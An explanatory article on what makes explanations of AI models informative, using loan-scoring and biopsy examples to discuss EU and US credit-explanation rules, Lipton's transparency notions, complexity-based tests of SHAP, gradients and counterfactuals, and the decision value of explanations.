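# Informative explanations of AI models: what they must reveal about inner structure and about the problem being solved

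## Where the demand for informative explanations comes from

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the field of research aimed at making the outputs of AI models understandable to the people who build the models, use them or are affected by them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues of roughly 400 works, found that interest spread through the research community from about 2017. An explanation may be a list of the inputs that mattered, a simpler approximation of the model, or a map of the model's internal computation. An explanation can be completely accurate and still teach its reader nothing, in which case researchers say it lacks informativeness.

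*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to a 32-year-old woman who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The paper gives no formula for the bank's model, so we will use a very simple one that adds her age in years, her income in thousands of dollars and twice her balance in thousands of dollars. The bank lends at 110 points or more, and she has 32 + 50 + 8 = 90.

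When a bank rejects a loan applicant and she asks why, it could give her any of three true answers. It could show her the formula for her score. It could tell her that, compared with other applicants, her small balance lost her the most points. Or it could explain that it built the model from old loans to predict who repays, and that borrowers with scores like hers repaid too seldom. The formula is mostly useful for checking the sum. She may find something she could change in the second answer, but she learns what the score is supposed to measure only from the third.

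Courts and regulators have had to choose among such answers. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a judgment about a mobile phone operator that refused a customer in Austria a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that merely handing over an algorithm is not an intelligible explanation. The customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the decision and how they were used, and it may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. According to NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the ruling, even a detailed step-by-step account of the procedure would fall short. Article 18 of a newer EU directive on consumer credit entitles borrowers to a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of an automated assessment,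 including its logic and risks. The directive applies from 20 November 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023).

American law requires less. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a rule published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender must state the specific principal reasons for a refusal, and failing to reach a qualifying score does not count as one. But under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted, so the notice can list "length of residence" without further explanation. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must name it, even though its bearing on creditworthiness may be unclear to her. The applicant learns which inputs the system scored, but the lender need not explain what they have to do with repaying a loan.

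### What there is to explain

A model is a program, learned from data, that turns an input into an output such as a score, a label or a text. Its parameters are the numbers learned in training. The loan score has three parameters, the weights 1, 1 and 2. The pass mark of 110 is not a parameter, because the bank chooses it. The model's decision function is the mapping from every possible input to its output.

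To train a model, developers collect examples with known answers, called labels. Here, the examples are past loans, and the labels record whether the borrower repaid. Developers also choose a training objective, the quantity that training optimizes, which is usually the model's error on those examples. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, typically a little at a time, to reduce the error. Together, the objective, labels and data determine the task that the model solves.

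A neural network has the same parts, but far more of them. Its simple units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Each layer's activations feed the next until the last layer produces the output. In 2019 Barredo Arrieta and colleagues described networks with hundreds of layers and millions of parameters, and language models now have billions. No developer decides what a given activation will stand for, so a person can have every parameter and still not know how the network gets from an application to a refusal.

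Some developers avoid the difficulty by choosing a model that people can read. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, cites FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which trains its credit models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, much as the loan score does, and converts the sum into a probability. Deep networks cannot be read directly, so developers usually rely on post-hoc explanations, which are produced after training. Three kinds are very common.

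A feature importance score measures how much an input feature (an item of the data, such as age) contributed to the output. If the average applicant is 40, earns $55,000 and has $12,000 in the bank, the average score is 119, and the refused applicant is below average by 8 points on age, 5 on income and 16 on balance. For a plain weighted sum like this one, SHAP, one of the most widely used importance methods, calculates these same differences. The CFPB's commentary accepts much the same method for finding a lender's principal reasons. The results depend a good deal on the point of comparison, though. Measured from zero instead of from the average, income contributes the most points, 50, and balance the fewest.

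A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. The loan score's gradients are its weights, so they are the same for everyone, but a deep network's gradients vary from one input to the next. For images, researchers often display gradients as a saliency map, which highlights the regions where a change would most affect the output. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel can produce a very different map.

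A counterfactual explanation gives a nearby input that would have received a different decision. In the example from Günther and colleagues, the bank advises the applicant to raise her balance to $14,000, which brings her to exactly 110 in the simple score. An income of $70,000 or an age of 52 would also be enough, so somebody has to choose which of these to tell her.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) gives a broader list of explanations, which also includes rules, typical examples, the parameters of a transparent substitute model, and summaries of a network's inner workings, such as its circuits (the subsets of components said to produce a particular behaviour).

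In Günther and colleagues' example, the applicant responds to the advice about her balance by planning to earn $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, and that saving more than the bank suggested can't hurt. Both assumptions are correct for the simple score. But if the bank uses a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees (chains of questions about the input), the border between approval and refusal can be so jagged that a slightly different balance or age gets her refused again. The counterfactual is correct for either model, and it doesn't reveal which kind the bank uses. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) formally defines how much an explanation has to rule out to count as informative.

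### Informing someone without opening the model

Lipton's paper is an early attempt to say what people want when they ask for interpretability, and it lists informativeness as one of those things. A model's output sometimes triggers an action directly, but often it goes to a person who then decides what to do. Lipton observes that when a person decides, the training objective may be to reduce error while the actual purpose is to give that person useful information, and the output alone may not contain much of it.

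In the analogy, a doctoral student asks her adviser where to send a paper, and the adviser names a conference without giving reasons. Even if the adviser is reasonably intelligent and the conference is the best one for the paper, the student can do very little with the answer except follow it or ignore it. She may know something the adviser doesn't, such as that the last experiment won't be finished before the deadline, but without the reasons she can't tell whether this changes the answer. A more accurate adviser would not solve this problem, because the student still couldn't combine the answer with her own knowledge.

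An adviser could help by mentioning a few similar papers and where they appeared, without describing how her brain works. Lipton points out that an explanation of a model can likewise be informative without revealing the model's inner workings. The example is a diagnosis model that supports its output by pointing to similar cases. One way to find these cases, which Lipton takes from earlier work, is to compare activations inside the network and pick the past patients whose activations are closest to the new patient's. The doctor is shown those patients, whose cases she knows how to think about, rather than the activations.

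Lipton acknowledges that explanations of this sort can be useful without accurately describing how a model reached its output. Similar cases, for example, can help a doctor but give a poor account of why the model produced its diagnosis. People's explanations of their own decisions can have the same weakness, since people may decide by one process and explain by another. Lipton cites admissions officials who attributed their decisions to applicants' "leadership" or "originality", but these reasons often disguised racial or gender discrimination. If developers tune explanations until users are satisfied, they may produce explanations that are plausible but false.

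Anyone who wants that account is after transparency, an understanding of the mechanism itself. Lipton finds three notions of it in circulation.

*Simulatability* is a property of the whole model, and requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The loan score easily meets this requirement, but a linear model with thousands of inputs or a sufficiently long list of rules does not. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule systems or decision trees are interpretable simply because of their type. A compact neural network could be easier to follow than a large enough tree. Trees complicate the notion further, because a person may easily work through the short path that leads to one patient's prediction even when the whole tree is too large to survey.

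*Decomposability* requires each part of a model (every input, parameter and calculation) to have an intuitive meaning, as when a node of a decision tree stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs don't meet this requirement. Lipton advises caution even when each part seems to have a plain meaning. For example, the weight connecting vaccination with flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model's inputs also include signs of old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

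*Algorithmic transparency* belongs to the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. In 2016 Lipton could point to no comparable guarantee for deep networks. (Human beings, Lipton notes, have none of these forms of transparency.)

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues adopted Lipton's three terms and ordered them so that a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This ordering holds only because they redefined algorithmic transparency as a user's understanding of how the model gets from input to output. Lipton used the term for understanding of the training algorithm, and in that sense the ordering fails. A network small enough to work through by hand can be simulatable even though nobody can prove anything about its training. A linear model built on obscure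 engineered inputs has a well-understood training procedure, but its parts mean nothing to anybody.

### A definition with two demands in it

The definition of informativeness that shaped this subject comes from the same survey. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues start from the use of models to support decisions. The problem a model solves is not the one its user faces, they write, so the user needs a great deal of information to connect the model's solution with her own decision. They conclude that explainable models "should give information about the problem being tackled". Their next sentence, however, reports that the work they surveyed is mostly aimed at extracting information about a model's inner relations. Their main example is methods that extract rules from a trained network. Almost everyone who proposes such a method justifies it as a simpler way of understanding what the model does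 internally.

The survey sorts its literature under nine goals, and informativeness has by far the most papers, with 111 different ones. Transferability, which means reusing a model or what it has learned elsewhere, is second with 50. Accessibility to non-experts has 31. Trustworthiness, which several authors call the primary aim of the field, has nine, and privacy has one. Informativeness is also the only goal for which the table lists the audience as "All". For the other goals, it lists particular groups, such as regulators, managers or people affected by decisions.

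A list that long may reflect the breadth of the category more than the strength of the demand, since nearly any explanation can be said to inform somebody of something. For a similar purpose, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, reviewed more than 100 publications and found 29 things that people want from explanations, from trust and fairness to debugging. Informativeness isn't among them. In their model, an explanation supplies information, the information helps a person understand the system, and that understanding serves whatever the person wanted. This arrangement seems better, and it would account for the "All" in the earlier table, because a regulator and a loan applicant want different things but both have to learn something to get them. Langer and colleagues also note that most of their sources only claim that explanations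 help, and that a minority offer evidence.

The definition doesn't specify what the person has to learn about. It conflates a demand about the model's structure with a demand about the problem, and an explanation can meet either one without the other. The formula gives the refused applicant the entire structure of the bank's model, so she could work out the score of anyone who told her three numbers. She still doesn't know which old loans the bank used, whether a late repayment counted as a repayment, or how often people with 90 points default. If the bank instead kept the formula to itself and showed her fifty past borrowers much like her, fifteen of whom defaulted, she would learn something about lending to people in her position, perhaps even whether she should want the loan, but she couldn't work out any of the model's weights.

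An explanation can describe a model's inner structure correctly and still mislead readers about the problem being solved. The vaccination weight was easy to read, but its sign changed with the choice of other inputs, so a reader who took it for a fact about flu could get the effect of vaccination backwards. If training has picked up real regularities in the data, the model's inner relations can teach us about the problem too. Scientists do examine models in the hope of finding hypotheses to test, and this must sometimes work. A method that extracts rules from a network meets the demand about structure if the rules are right, but whether it also gives information about the problem has to be shown separately. The table lists its 111 papers under a single heading whether or not anyone has shown this.

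## What an explanation rules out about the model

To inform the refused loan applicant about the bank's model, the advice would have had to rule out either the simple sum or the jagged random forest. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, build a general test on this idea. (They later changed the title to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*)

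The test starts from what the recipient already knows. She may know that the model is a decision tree with at most three questions on any path, or only that it is some function of her data. Either way, her knowledge defines a class F of possible decision functions. Once the bank tells her its prediction, she can discard every function in F that gives a different output for her inputs, which leaves a class P. The explanation then lets her discard every function in P that is inconsistent with it, which leaves a class Q. The explanation is *non-trivial* if this last step removes at least one function. It is *informative* if Q is also less complex than P, though "less complex" needs a careful definition.

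Suppose a bank asks only three yes/no questions: whether the applicant has a job, whether she has savings, and whether she has repaid a loan before. There are 2³ = 8 possible sets of answers, and a model is a table with a decision for each. Each entry can be "approve" or "refuse", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible models. The bank refuses an applicant who has savings but has no job and has never repaid a loan. This settles one entry and leaves 128 models. The bank then explains that she would have got the loan if she'd had a job, which settles a second entry and rules out half of the remaining models, leaving 64. She still knows nothing about the other six entries, because for each of them 32 of the 64 models approve and 32 refuse.

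Now suppose she knows in advance that the bank looks at only one of the three answers. There are six such models, because the bank could favour either answer to any of the questions. The refusal leaves three of them: approve people with a job, approve people without savings, or approve people who have repaid a loan. The explanation leaves only the first, so she knows what the bank would decide for everyone. She learned far more from the same explanation than before because she knew more to begin with.

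### Fitting random labels

Counting stops working when inputs can take any value, because there are infinitely many functions both before and after the explanation. Günther and colleagues therefore use Rademacher complexity, a standard quantity in learning theory. To calculate it, draw n inputs at random, x₁ to xₙ, and toss a coin for each to give it a label σ of +1 or −1. Then search the class for the function f whose outputs best match these meaningless labels, and average the quality of the match over all draws and coin tosses:

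Rₙ(F) = average of [ max over f in F of (1/n) × (σ₁f(x₁) + σ₂f(x₂) + … + σₙf(xₙ)) ]

The explanation is informative if it lowers the complexity, so that Rₙ(Q) < Rₙ(P). According to *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a class has high complexity when it can fit random labels well. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a class that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1, while a class with a single function has a complexity of 0 because that function cannot adapt to the labels. Linear models with bounded weights are in between. According to *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023), their complexity shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so with a hundred times as many random labels, they fit them about a tenth as well.

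For the loan table with n = 1, the complexity is the share of applicants whose decision is still open, because the class can fit either label for a randomly drawn applicant if some of its functions approve her and others refuse her. If all eight sets of answers are equally common, the explanation lowers the complexity from 7/8 to 6/8 among all the tables and from 6/8 to 0 among the single-question rules, so it is informative in both cases.

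One extra table entry was enough because one applicant in eight has exactly those answers. When ages, incomes and balances vary continuously, the probability of drawing an applicant with exactly the inputs named in an explanation is zero. Learning the model's output at that point rules out many functions, but if the class is rich enough, the remaining functions can fit random labels as well as before on any sample anyone will actually draw.

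Most of Günther and colleagues' proofs rest on two general facts. If the remaining functions can still fit every labelling of almost every sample, their complexity is still maximal, so the explanation was not informative. If they fit less well in some situation with positive probability, such as when all the sample points land near the applicant, their overall complexity is lower. An informative explanation therefore has to restrict the model over a region that contains some applicants, either directly or with the help of what the recipient already knows.

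### Obvious cases and a less obvious one

If a bank explains a refusal by repeating that its model refused the applicant, the explanation is perfectly faithful, in that it matches the model's output. But it is trivial, because it rules out nothing about the model. Any explanation that doesn't depend on the model is trivial for the same reason, such as one that always names the applicant's largest input, or a plausible story the bank made up.

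A gradient is highly informative if the applicant knows that the score is linear. She has 90 points, and the gradient gives her the weights 1, 1 and 2. Her inputs multiplied by these weights already come to 90, so there is no constant to add and she has recovered the whole formula. (If she had known the weights beforehand, the same gradient would have been trivial.)

Günther and colleagues then allow the linear functions to have tiny wiggles. Suppose the bank adds 0.01 × sin(1000 × balance) to the loan score, with the balance in thousands of dollars. This never changes the score by more than a hundredth of a point, but the gradient for the balance now swings between −8 and 12, depending on the applicant's exact balance. If she knows only that the score is within a hundredth of a point of some linear function, she can learn about the wiggle at her balance from the gradient, but nothing about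 the overall trend. The gradient is therefore uninformative, even though every function in the class is almost linear.

Gradients do no better on decision trees with at most three questions in a row. A tree's output changes only at its thresholds, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A zero gradient is non-trivial because it rules out trees with a threshold at exactly the applicant's age, income or balance. But moving such a threshold very slightly can leave every decision in the sample unchanged, so the remaining trees can fit random labels as well as the full set of trees can.

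### What the common methods rule out

Gradients are uninformative among all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. The proof takes the function that best fits the random labels and alters it only inside a ball around the applicant, small enough to contain none of the sample points. The altered function matches the bank's model inside the ball, including its gradient, and still fits the labels as well as before. Gradients are also uninformative among all polynomials, since a polynomial of high enough degree can pass through any sample and still have the required gradient.

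Blocking this construction requires limiting how quickly the gradient can change, not just how steep the functions can be. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, a forecast based on it is off by at most βr²/2 at a distance r. Suppose the applicant's score rises by 2 points per thousand dollars and she considers adding $10,000 to her balance. With β = 0.1, the forecast is a gain of 20 points, give or take 5. With β = 1, it is 20 points, give or take 50, so her score might fall. The gradient counts as informative in both cases, because the definition requires only that complexity fall by some amount, however small. Günther and colleagues leave open which values of β are good enough in practice.

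SHAP is uninformative among decision trees of unlimited depth, even though it combines the applicant's values with those of other people and averages the model's outputs. Its importance scores always add up to the difference between her output and the average output (−29 points in her case). Apart from that average, the scores depend only on the model's outputs for people who share at least one exact value with her, such as a balance of exactly $4,000. Randomly drawn people almost surely share none. A deep tree can therefore put each of them in a tiny box with whatever label the coin produced, keep the outputs for people who do share a value with her unchanged, and adjust the other outputs until the average is right again. SHAP is informative for trees with at most K questions in a row if the sample is large enough. Such trees have at most 2ᴷ boxes, and some samples use up all of them, which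 leaves too little freedom to correct the average.

An additive model sums a separate function of each input, and SHAP recovers each input's contribution exactly. More surprisingly, the SHAP scores are still uninformative if these functions are trees of unlimited depth. The applicant may know exactly what a balance of $4,000 contributes to her score without knowing what $4,001 would contribute.

SHAP can also fail for simple models if the inputs are closely related. In an example from Günther and colleagues, two inputs are always equal, and the model is constant on each square of a known grid and has a known average. The SHAP scores depend on the model's outputs for unequal pairs, which never occur, and place no limit on its outputs for equal pairs.

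An anchor explains a decision with a rule, for example that the bank refuses 95% of applicants under 35 who have less than $5,000. If the model can be a decision tree of unlimited depth, this rule is uninformative, because the tree can place the 5% of exceptions in tiny boxes around any sample points the rule covers. If the rule has no exceptions, every function that fits it must refuse everyone it covers, so the anchor is informative however deep the tree. When the depth is limited, even anchors with exceptions are informative.

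How much a counterfactual rules out depends on what the bank guarantees about it. A weak counterfactual is any input that receives a different decision. It settles the decision only at that point, so it is uninformative among deep trees, continuous functions and differentiable functions. A strong counterfactual is the *closest* such input. It is informative for all three classes because everyone closer to the applicant must receive the same decision as she did. Practical algorithms search nearby only until they find some point with a different decision, which gives a weak counterfactual. This can still be informative if the tree has limited depth, since separating the new point uses up one of the tree's boxes, or if the output cannot change faster than a known rate and the bank discloses the score at the new point.

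Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem, because Günther and colleagues' negative results hold for any number of uninformative explanations. Having an honest bank that calculates everything exactly doesn't help either, because the proofs already assume this. In practice, LIME, which fits a simple model to outputs near the applicant, and KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate SHAP scores, both hide random sets of inputs. *The Query Channel* (2026) shows that this procedure may fail to recover a simple, valid explanation even when there is one.

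There is reason to expect similar results for other methods. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular methods, including gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP, all approximate the model locally. They differ only in what they treat as local and how they measure approximation error.

Günther and colleagues argue that explaining a single decision necessarily restricts what the model can do at other inputs, because all the practical methods probe the model there. This applies even when an applicant only wants to know why the bank refused *her* and has no interest in reconstructing its model. She also needs to know about other inputs herself, since asking whether saving more would help means asking what the model would output for somebody with a larger balance.

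### When importance scores are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) had already proved, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, that importance scores can fail to answer this kind of question. Suppose the applicant has only the importance scores and wants to know whether a slightly larger balance would raise or lower her own score. If she ignored them and guessed "raise" with a probability of 70%, she would be right about 70% of the time for models in which a larger balance raises her score and about 30% of the time for models in which it lowers her score. The two success rates of a blind guess always add up to 100%. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the importance scores are *complete* and *linear* and the class of models is moderately rich, no way of reading them can guarantee a higher total.

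Scores are complete if they add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline, such as the training data. They are linear if, whenever a model only adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would have received on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input, often an all-black image, to the actual input.

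Suppose a model scores people on their balance alone. Completeness requires the importance of the balance to equal the model's output minus its average output. An importance score of −16 therefore means that the applicant's output is 16 points below average. The output could be rising or falling with balance at that point, as long as its values elsewhere give the right average. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that for any importance score and any behaviour near the applicant, there is a model that has both. Such a model needs only a few straight pieces, and reasonably large ReLU networks, a common type that replaces negative values with zero, can represent it exactly.

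A gradient gives the right direction for a small enough change. This is consistent with the finding that gradients are uninformative among all differentiable functions, because in that class "small enough" can mean less than a cent.

Importance scores can also fail on simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the curves axⁿ − x, with n fixed and a drawn at random from a bell curve. At x = 1, for a range of baselines, the importance score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual inputs cannot capture some extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and recommends scoring groups instead. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) finds that local SHAP scores and LIME do not reliably detect which inputs matter locally, even when the inputs are independent and the calculations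 are exact.

### Simpler models, or explanations that cover a region

The first of two remedies Günther and colleagues propose is for the provider to disclose that the model belongs to a suitably simple class, such as shallow trees or models whose gradients change slowly. This need not make the model much less accurate. They point to image classifiers that other researchers have trained to have low curvature and that still perform well. But developers would have to aim for such properties deliberately. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle but come with no guarantee, because standard training optimizes for prediction and does not build in the structure they require.

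The second remedy leaves the model unchanged and adds to the explanation. Along with the gradient, the provider could state a radius around the applicant and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within it. If the functions are also known not to be too steep, this makes the gradient informative. In effect, the provider promises only that the model is simple near this applicant. Anchors without exceptions and strong counterfactuals already work this way. They are informative about trees of any depth, so the paper's original title, which said that informative explanations exist only for simple functions, overstated its theorems.

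In their 2026 paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data and explained why it refused a loan to an applicant without savings. The advice was to open a savings account and build it up to 100 marks. According to the card, any larger amount would also work, provided that she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. The tree refuses similar applicants under 26.5 years old for the same reason, and the same advice applies to them. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative if it comes with a region in which it holds, whether that region surrounds the new point or the applicant herself. The region could still be uselessly small, so the card has to give its size.

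A similar theorem holds for SHAP. Its scores become informative if the provider guarantees that they vary little enough within a region that contains some of the population. Amoukou and Brunel's method, R-LOCO, also uses regions. It divides the inputs into regions where similar features matter and derives each person's scores from the region she falls into.

An explanation can be stable and still mislead people. In one of Günther and colleagues' examples, a model predicts heart disease, and the SHAP score for age appears to rise with age across a patient and the 50 most similar patients. Yet the predicted risk falls if only the patient's age increases. Changing the age also changes the SHAP scores of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, which a plot of the scores for age doesn't show. The card for doctors therefore shows how much the prediction itself can change with age. Günther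 and colleagues treat informativeness as a minimum requirement, which does not ensure that people will read an explanation correctly or make better decisions with it.

### Real networks are not arbitrary functions

A bank's network comes from a particular architecture, data set and training procedure, and these may well make smooth functions more likely than ones with wiggles a cent wide. If the class contained only the networks that training actually produces, rather than all differentiable functions, gradients and SHAP scores might be informative. The definition allows for this, since the recipient's background knowledge can be anything, but none of the theorems cover it.

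Bilodeau and colleagues did test trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets, and sampled 20 test inputs. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, to see whether raising it raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but every method was close to chance on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough for gradients to be reliable.

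The objection is therefore partly right about gradients, but it offers little support for SHAP, at least on these two questions. The experiments are limited because the networks for tabular data were small and each image feature was a single pixel, which makes the test severe, since one pixel rarely matters much.

Günther and colleagues answer the objection differently. They concede that a bank would be unlikely to use a bizarre decision function, but point out that the applicant can't take this for granted. This seems correct. If the explanation is informative only for smooth models, she also needs to know that the model is smooth, and someone has to state and check this.

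Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated queries can answer some questions about a model without any importance scores. To detect whether the output changes by at least ε as one input varies over a range δ, a user can query the model at n random values of that input. The probability of success is at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ, where L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With L = 1, five queries have a better than 90% chance of detecting a 1% change in the output over a 5% range of the input. Varying ten inputs at once requires roughly 20,000 queries for the same chance. But the guarantee requires the user to already know L, which no finite number of queries can establish, because the output could always jump between two queried points.

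Pooling information from many users doesn't easily get around this either. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study auditors who collect decisions and explanations and check whether they are consistent with one another. The bounds they prove on how many queries this takes are discouraging. A limit on the model's complexity must therefore come from someone who can inspect the model or who built the limit into it. An inspector can check a decision tree by counting its questions, but for a neural network she would need a proof that the limit holds or a training method that enforces it.

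## What an explanation is worth to someone making a decision

An explanation can rule out many models without changing what its reader does. The refused applicant could learn exactly how the bank counts her age and still have no better plan than to save more money. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman measure explanations by how much they improve decisions.

The main example is a doctor deciding whether a patient should have a biopsy. She has two possible *actions*, and the world has two possible *states*, since the patient either has the disease or doesn't. A *utility* function u(a, s) gives the worth of action a in state s. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Going without one is worth a fixed amount in either state, set here at 0.5. Anything the doctor observes before deciding, such as an X-ray, a prediction or an explanation, is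 a *signal*.

Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. If the doctor knows nothing else, a biopsy is worth 0.4 on average, so she performs none and gets 0.5. A model then divides the patients evenly into a high-risk half, of whom 70% have the disease, and a low-risk half, of whom 10% do. A biopsy is worth 0.7 for a high-risk patient but only 0.1 for a low-risk one, so she biopsies only the high-risk half. Her average rises to (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6, so the prediction is worth 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

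The general formula imagines an ideal agent that knows how often each signal v occurs together with each state s. From this it calculates p(s | v), the probability of each state given the signal, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Its average result with the signal V is:

R(V) = average over v of [ max over a of Σₛ p(s | v) × u(a, s) ]

Without a signal, it has to take the same action for everyone:

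R(∅) = max over a of Σₛ p(s) × u(a, s)

The *value of information* is R(V) − R(∅). It can't be negative, because the agent can ignore the signal. Nobody with the same signal can do better on average than R(V).

Next, the doctor gets an explanation along with the prediction, and we assume she can't read the raw data. The explanation splits the high-risk patients evenly into a group with a 95% risk and a group with a 45% risk. For a patient at 45%, a biopsy is worth less than 0.5, so she cancels it. Her average is now ¼ × 0.95 + ¼ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.6125, which makes the explanation worth 0.0125.

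The whole gain comes from the cancelled biopsies. If the explanation had divided the high-risk patients into groups with risks of 85% and 55%, she would still have performed a biopsy on all of them, and her average would have stayed at 0.6. She would have known more about each patient, but this would not have improved her decision.

### Why an ideal agent needs no explanation

An agent that can make full use of the raw data gains nothing from an explanation, however good. Guo and colleagues call this Proposition 1, and the proof takes four steps:

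1. An explanation method takes the patient's data x and the prediction ŷ and computes an explanation z from them. The same x and ŷ therefore always give the same z.
2. Take all the patients with a particular x and ŷ. They all have the same z, so learning z doesn't single out any of them, and the share who have the disease stays the same: p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ).
3. Since the probabilities haven't changed, neither has the expected utility of any action, and the agent chooses as it did before.
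4. This is true for every x and ŷ, so the averages are equal too: R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

By the same reasoning, even the prediction is worth nothing to an ideal agent that already has all of the model's inputs.

Guo and colleagues derive the result from a theorem the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. One signal is a *garbling* of another if someone could produce it from the other without knowing the state, either by a fixed calculation or by adding random noise. Blackwell showed that a garbling is never worth more than the original in any decision. Conversely, if one signal is worth at least as much as another in every decision, the other is a garbling of it. The theorem also covers methods such as LIME, which use random samples, because the randomness doesn't depend on whether the patient is ill.

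This is consistent with the finding that an explanation can inform a loan applicant by ruling out possible models. The ideal agent already knows how every combination of data, prediction and explanation relates to the disease, and is uncertain only about the patient. The applicant, however, doesn't know the decision function the bank uses to compute the explanation. She could not have worked out the explanation from her own data and the refusal, so step 1 fails for her.

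The same formulas can put a value on what an applicant learns from an explanation. The bank in the earlier example looks at only one of three answers, and it has refused an applicant with savings, no job and no record of repaying a loan. Three rules are still possible. If they are equally likely and she has time to change one answer before she reapplies, her chance of picking the right one without an explanation is 1/3. Once the bank tells her that she would have got the loan if she'd had a job, she is certain to succeed. If the loan is worth 1 to her, the explanation is worth 2/3.

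Unlike the ideal agent, no doctor knows the probability of disease for every possible X-ray. Guo and colleagues suggest that a doctor may find an explanation easier to connect with the disease than the raw data, or may use it to judge whether the prediction is right. Both uses require some prior knowledge. A doctor who knows nothing about how the data, the predictions and the disease are related can't judge the explanation, so it would have to include the relevant fact directly, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

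### Three values of an explanation

The *theoretic value* is R(X) − R(∅), the most that anyone could gain from the patient's data. It depends only on the decision and the data, so it is the same for every explanation. If it is close to zero, using the data to distinguish between patients barely improves the decision, and researchers should test their explanations on a different one.

The *human-complementary value* is R(X) − R(A), where A is the decisions people make without the explanation. Guo and colleagues calculate R(A) by showing the ideal agent the doctor's decision instead of the patient's data. The difference measures how much useful information the doctor's decisions don't reflect. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proposes using such gaps to design explanations that draw attention to information the AI's predictions reflect but people's decisions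 don't.

R(A) measures the information in people's decisions, which can differ from how good the decisions are. A doctor who was wrong every time would get a perfect R(A), because the ideal agent could do the opposite. People may therefore still have room to improve even when the complementary value is low.

The *behavioural value* of an explanation is how much better people actually do with it than without it, and it can be negative. Researchers measure it with an experiment, ideally one that randomly assigns who sees the explanation.

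In the biopsy example, suppose the data support only the three risks of 95%, 45% and 10%. Then R(X) is 0.6125 and the theoretic value is 0.1125. If doctors already perform biopsies on exactly the high-risk half, R(A) is 0.6 and the complementary value is 0.0125. If the explanation leads them to cancel half of the biopsies at 45%, its behavioural value is 0.00625, which is half of what they could still gain.

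Guo and colleagues also compare explanations by what each would be worth by itself, R(Z) − R(∅). An explanation can score zero on this measure and still help. For example, a note that the model is often wrong is the same for every patient, so it doesn't show who is ill, but it may lead a doctor to rely on her own examination.

### X-rays, reviews and a model trained on toxic comments

Guo and colleagues tried the framework on hospital data. The state was whether a patient's blood tests indicated cardiac dysfunction, and a model predicted this from chest X-rays. The payoff for going without a biopsy was again 0.5. Every X-ray is unique, so an ideal agent that had memorised the data would seem to diagnose every patient perfectly. To avoid this, they grouped similar cases and checked the results on cases they had set aside.

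The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. The comparison covered LIME, SHAP and two methods that show the most similar past case, one with the same predicted label and the other with a different label. Similar cases were worth more by themselves than LIME or SHAP, but all four methods were worth far less than 0.12.

The study simulated doctors' decisions by applying a rule to labels from the radiology reports; no doctors took part. The complementary value was again about 0.12. This implies that the simulated decisions contained almost nothing the ideal agent could use, which may be due more to the crude rule than to doctors' ability. On their own, the explanations added little to these decisions.

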